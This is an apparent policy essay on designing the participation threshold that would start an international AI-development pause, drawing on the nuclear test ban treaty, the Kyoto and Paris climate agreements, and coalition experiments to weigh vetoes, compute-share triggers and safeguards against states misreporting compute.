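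In autumn 2026, 188 states had signed the nuclear test ban treaty and 179 had ratified it, including only 35 of the 44 that must ratify before it enters into force, according to *Что такое ДВЗЯИ* (2026), an explainer in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists the other nine. The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified; India, Pakistan and North Korea have done neither; and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023.

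The list has worked as designed against token signatures. Tonga, which is not on the list, became the 179th state to ratify in July 2026, and this brought the treaty no closer to entering into force. The last listed state to ratify was Indonesia, in February 2012, according to Global Issues' *UN chief appeals for countries to sign nuclear test-ban treaty* (2021). Since then, the number of ratifications among listed states has fallen from 36 to 35.

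Vetoes can also reinforce one another. Russia revoked its ratification to put itself on the same footing as the United States, and its foreign ministry blames American policy for the deadlock, as Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) reports. Each holdout can point to another without admitting that it would refuse anyway. If a pause named A, B and C, then A and C could each claim to be waiting for the other.

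The treaty has had some effect in the meantime. Governments have set off more than 2,000 nuclear test explosions since 1945, but fewer than 12 in the past three decades, according to Robert Floyd, who heads the treaty's organisation. However, the largest nuclear powers had already carried out hundreds of tests each, so they gave up less by stopping than an AI developer would by pausing in the middle of a race. Even this restraint looks shaky, because the United States and Russia both threatened in late 2025 to resume testing.

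For a pause, a list of two or three states would create fewer vetoes than a list of 44. A and B belong on the list because a pause that left out either one would let a leading developer continue. Adding a chip-producing state would strengthen the export rules but would also give that state a veto.

### Kyoto and Paris

To take effect, two climate treaties each required ratification by at least 55 states and coverage of at least 55% of emissions, though they measured that percentage against different totals. A compound pause trigger might similarly combine a number of states with a share of compute.

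Under Article 25, the Kyoto Protocol could take effect only after at least 55 parties to the United Nations climate convention had ratified it, including industrialised states that together accounted for at least 55% of the industrialised states' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The protocol used the 1990 figure each state had reported by the day of adoption, in December 1997. A government that disliked the result in 2002 therefore could not change its share by closing factories or correcting its inventory. It also could not have planned its 1990 emissions around the trigger, because nobody had drafted it yet.

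Iceland became the 55th party in May 2002, which met the head count, but meeting the emissions condition took another two and a half years. The United States, which accounted for 36.1% of the total, had rejected the protocol in March 2001. That left the other countries with 63.9%, only 8.9 points above the 55% threshold, so Russia, with 17.4%, had a veto. Japan, with 8.5%, gained one too when Australia, with 2.1%, also refused to join.

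Russia used its position. In late 2001 the parties raised the credit it could claim for carbon stored in managed forests from 17.6 to 33 million tonnes a year. In May 2004 the European Union agreed terms for Russia to join the World Trade Organization, and President Vladimir Putin said Russia would move faster towards ratification. Both sides denied trading one for the other. Russia ratified that November, raising the share from 44.2% to 61.6%, and the protocol entered into force in February 2005.

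The American withdrawal also hurt Russia, which had hoped to sell spare emission permits to the United States. But Russia owed some of its leverage to the fixed data. Its emissions had fallen by more than a third in the 1990s, after the Soviet economy collapsed, yet the trigger still used its 1990 emissions to set its weight.

The same thing can happen in the five-state example. Under a plain 75% rule, the pause can start without E as long as A, B and one other state join. If B refuses, the remaining four hold exactly 75 units, so E can block the pause with its 8 units. A share trigger gives some states vetoes that its drafters did not write into it, and which states hold them can change each time a state refuses.

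The Paris Agreement avoided this by counting emissions from all countries. Article 21 required 55 parties accounting for an estimated 55% of global greenhouse gas emissions to join before the agreement took effect. China held about 20.1% and the United States 17.9%, so the rest of the world could have met the condition even if neither joined. States met it on 5 October 2016, less than ten months after adopting the agreement, and the agreement entered into force on 4 November.

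The Paris Agreement's emissions figures were fixed too, but they came from different years. Each state's share was calculated from the latest inventory it had submitted by the day of adoption. China's inventory covered 2005 and the American one covered 2013, although China's emissions had grown by more than half since 2005. In a pause agreement, a state could exploit such a rule by submitting its new figures late, so it is safer to use figures from a single date for all states.

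A pause can't easily avoid vetoes the way the Paris Agreement did, because AI compute is far more concentrated than emissions. If the threshold is a share t of the world's compute, any state that holds more than 1 − t has a veto. At a 75% threshold, any state with more than a quarter of the compute has one. If the United States has about 72%, it has a veto at every threshold above 28%. It might also be able to start a pause without China, so the American government would have good reason to insist that the treaty name China.

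### How people choose a threshold

*Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties* (Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice, 2003) uses a three-stage game to explain why a government that intends to stay out of a treaty would agree to a minimum number of members. Countries first set the minimum, then decide whether to sign, and finally choose their policies, such as how much to pollute. In equilibrium, some countries sign and others don't, and the minimum holds the coalition together because one departure would end it. The countries that stay out still accept the rule because they enjoy the cleaner air that the members pay for.

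C would have a less friendly reason to accept a minimum, since it gains from a pause by overtaking the members. It might therefore argue for a low threshold during drafting and then decline to help meet it.

McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund (2011), in *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, tested a similar game in a laboratory. They put 72 people into fixed groups of six for 20 rounds. In each round, the players voted for a threshold between one and six. They could see one another's votes and had 60 seconds to change their own. The most popular number became the threshold. Then each player decided whether to join, knowing how many others had already joined or refused.

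Everyone started the round with 10 points. If enough players joined, each member gave up those 10 points, and every contribution paid 4.5 points to all six players, members or not. If too few joined, everybody kept their 10 points. (In half the sessions three players received 5 points per contribution and three received 4, which made no significant difference to how often agreements formed.)

In one version of the experiment, every contribution paid out, so the group earned most if all six members joined. In the other, only the first three contributions paid out, so any more were wasted.

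| | All six should join | Three are enough |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds in which any agreement formed | 102 of 120 | 57 of 120 |
| Rounds in which players chose the most efficient threshold | 86 | 59 |
| Agreements formed at that threshold | 82 | 28 |
| Average earnings, as a share of the maximum | 87.5% | 68.7% |

The second version went badly because some players refused deals that would have earned them more. With a threshold of three and equal payoffs, a member finished with 13.5 points and an outsider with 23.5. A player who blocked the agreement by refusing to join finished with 10, giving up 3.5 points to stop others from free riding. Players who had voted for this threshold caused 18 of the 31 failures under it. Groups chose a threshold of six in another 31 rounds, although the three extra contributions added no benefit. Members still earned 13.5 points, but nobody could earn more by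 staying out.

McEvoy and colleagues attribute this to a dislike of inequality. A later experiment weakens another possible explanation, that players in fixed groups refused in order to look tough in later rounds. In that experiment, published in 2015, the same economists reshuffled the groups so that no group met twice, and players still often blocked profitable agreements.

If governments behave similarly, A might reject a pause that leaves C and D training, even if it believes the pause would make it safer. A would probably object more strongly than the players did, because C and D could use their extra training to overtake it, which outsiders in the laboratory couldn't do with their extra points. This supports naming the main rivals, but not naming everybody. The laboratory groups did reach agreement in 82 of the 86 rounds where they chose a threshold of six, but all six players knew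 that they would profit from a deal, and several of the 44 test-ban states may see no profit in one.

Neither study allows misreporting. The threshold in both is a number of members, and the laboratory software showed every decision as players made it. Nobody in either game has to estimate a total, so the results apply to open refusal and free riding. They don't test tactics that involve compute figures.

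### Safeguards and their costs

Drafters can add protections to any of the designs, such as a cut-off date. This copies Kyoto's method: it fixes each state's compute as of one day and ignores later changes. A could then sell or ship as many chips as it liked after that date without affecting the trigger. If governments know the date in advance, they will rearrange their clusters beforehand, as the Soviet Union did with its tanks. The agency could avoid this by picking the date at random from the previous six months, if sales records let it reconstruct who held what on that day.

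The drawback is that compute figures go out of date much faster than emissions figures do. Kyoto's data was 14 years old when Russia ratified. At the growth rate Stanford HAI reports, a one-year-old compute figure would cover only 30% of the chips in existence. The signatories' share can change too. Suppose that compute in Case 2 grows 3.3-fold in a year among the signatories and fourfold outside. The official share would still be 78%, but the true one would be 74.5%. Setting a new date every six months would limit the drift, but would give governments another chance to influence the count each time.

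A margin above the threshold allows for measurement error. If estimates can miss 5 units outside the coalition, the share in Case 2 could be wrong by nearly 4 points. For confidence that the share is at least 75%, the rule should require an estimate of 79%. The next table shows how such a margin affects two kinds of manipulation. In the last column, A, B and C have signed and hold 82 units, and a blocker exaggerates how much D and E have.

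| Estimated share needed | Units C must hide to start the pause in Case 1 | Units a blocker must invent to stop A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 6.7 | Just over 9.3 |
| 77% | 9.1 | Just over 6.5 |
| 79% | 11.4 | Just over 3.8 |
| 80% | 12.5 (more than C has) | 2.5 or slightly more |

At 80%, C can no longer start the pause alone, but a blocker needs to invent only slightly more than a quarter as many units as at 75%. The margin also delays honest coalitions. Case 2 would fail at 79%, even though its true share is 78%. A half-point margin on the ballast water trigger would have prevented the premature excitement over Indonesia's ratification, but the convention would then still have fallen short after Finland ratified.

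Whether to accept this trade depends on which error seems worse. A government that fears falling behind will prefer a wide margin, because a false start would stop its developers while C's continued. Someone who thinks superintelligence is close and likely to be fatal will worry more about a pause that never begins. One compromise is to start the pause at 79% or above, refuse to start it below 71%, and send any result in between to a recount.

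A verification period would allow time for that recount. The signatories would provisionally meet the trigger, inspectors would check the figures, and the pause would begin only if the result held. The test-ban treaty shows that states can build much of the verification system before that period starts. Work on the treaty's monitoring network began in 1997, and Floyd told Kommersant that more than 90% of the planned 337 facilities were ready. Russia finished the last of its 32 in December 2023, soon after revoking its ratification. But on-site inspections can't begin until the treaty enters into force, so the treaty's organisation only rehearses them, most recently in Namibia with about 250 experts from more than 60 countries.

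A pause agreement could go further and require each state to admit inspectors from the day it joins. That would leave less to check at the end, though non-signatories could still refuse. If the final check took 120 days, the time the web draft allows for registering clusters, the world's compute would meanwhile grow by almost half at Stanford HAI's rate. Developers would also know roughly when they had to stop and might rush to finish their largest training runs. The signatories could ban new runs above a certain size during the check, but if the count failed, they would have held back for nothing.

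The last safeguard is to leave out the lapse condition, so that A can't end the pause for everyone by selling a few units to D. Under Article 55 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty doesn't end merely because it falls below the number of parties it needed to enter into force, unless the treaty says otherwise. The Kyoto Protocol stayed in force after Canada left in 2012, as did the Paris Agreement after the United States left in 2020.

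This design is less flexible. If the signatories' share really fell to 50%, they would have to leave one by one, after the required notice, or negotiate an end together. Some governments might refuse to join on those terms. An intermediate rule could require a vote when two successive counts put the share below, say, 65%. A would then have to move a lot of compute and also win the vote.

### One compound design, worked through

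Suppose the pause starts only if A and B both sign and the signatories together hold at least 75% of independently estimated compute, with each cluster counted towards its owner's state. At first, each state's companies own exactly the compute inside its borders. If compute is counted honestly, the pause starts in Case 2, but not if A, C, D and E sign without B, even though they hold the required 75 units.

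C will struggle to start the pause by hiding chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that sales records might leave about 5% of the world's chips without a known owner. Even if C owned all of those chips and the estimators left them out, A and B would have 70 of the 95 units counted, or 73.7%. To start the pause, C would also need to hide 1.7 units that the records did trace.

Those untraced chips are more useful to A if it wants to block the pause in Case 2. If some of them really belong to the signatories' companies, A can claim that C owns them through intermediaries. Reassigning just over 3 units would bring the share below 75%, because each unit added to C's total comes out of the signatories' total. Using the median of several institutes' estimates would make this harder, unless the institutes all relied on the same leaked evidence.

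Shipping chips to D no longer blocks the pause, but A's company can still block it by selling just over 3 units to a company in D and leasing them back.

In Case 1, all sixty small states can join without moving the share from 70%. But C could combine one of those signatures with the ownership rule. If a shell company registered in a small signatory bought 5 of C's units and leased them back, the estimators would credit the signatories with 75 units and the pause would activate, although C would still run all 12 of its units on its own territory. The small state could order the shell company to stop, but it could not enter C's data centres, and it might have signed as a favour to C.

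Counting clusters by who ultimately profits from them would expose a crude version of this scheme. Another option is to credit the signatories with a cluster only if both its owner and its location are in signatory states. C's shell company would then add nothing, but A could lower the share by either shipping chips or selling them. A cut-off date works better because it excludes both sales if they happen after that date. If C had set up the shell company before that date, estimators would have to discover who controlled it.

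Even with a cut-off date and no lapse condition, A could try to inflate C's estimated compute, and A and B could each refuse to ratify. Removing the names would remove B's veto but not A's, and A might then have to stop while B continued, which A would probably never accept. So in this example, naming B has little downside if A wouldn't sign without B anyway.

### If compute is the wrong thing to count

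All the share designs assume that a state's compute is a reasonable guide to what its AI developers can do. But Scher and colleagues note that the same amount of training computation produces more capable models as algorithms and data improve. They estimate that "potentially much more" capable models could fit under their training limit by the time an agreement took effect.

This matters for the trigger because states don't all have the same algorithms. If C's researchers were a year ahead of everyone else's, the threefold yearly gain in efficiency that Scher and colleagues cite would let its 12 units do the work of 36. The signatories in Case 2 would then hold 78 of 124 effective units, or 63%, even though every declaration was true. A plain chip count also gives the same weight to clusters used to answer customers' questions and clusters used to train new models, though owners could switch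 a cluster between the two.

The best reply is that inspectors can count chips, since developers need thousands of them for frontier work, whereas an algorithm can fit on a memory stick. A trigger that adjusted for algorithms would require each state to reveal its best methods or submit its models for testing, and C could make its models look weak, just as it could hide chips. The added room for manipulation would probably outweigh the gain in accuracy.

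The research ban that Scher and colleagues propose would also slow the drift among members. Naming A and B also helps because drafters can choose which states to name based on the quality of their developers as well as their compute. If C had exceptional researchers, drafters could name C too, but that would add another veto.

The reply is weaker for a state that nobody thought to name in the trigger. Research bans bind only members, and a non-signatory with few chips barely affects the share of chips that members hold. If its researchers found a way to train advanced models with much less computing power, the trigger could be met without manipulation while a dangerous project continued outside the pause.
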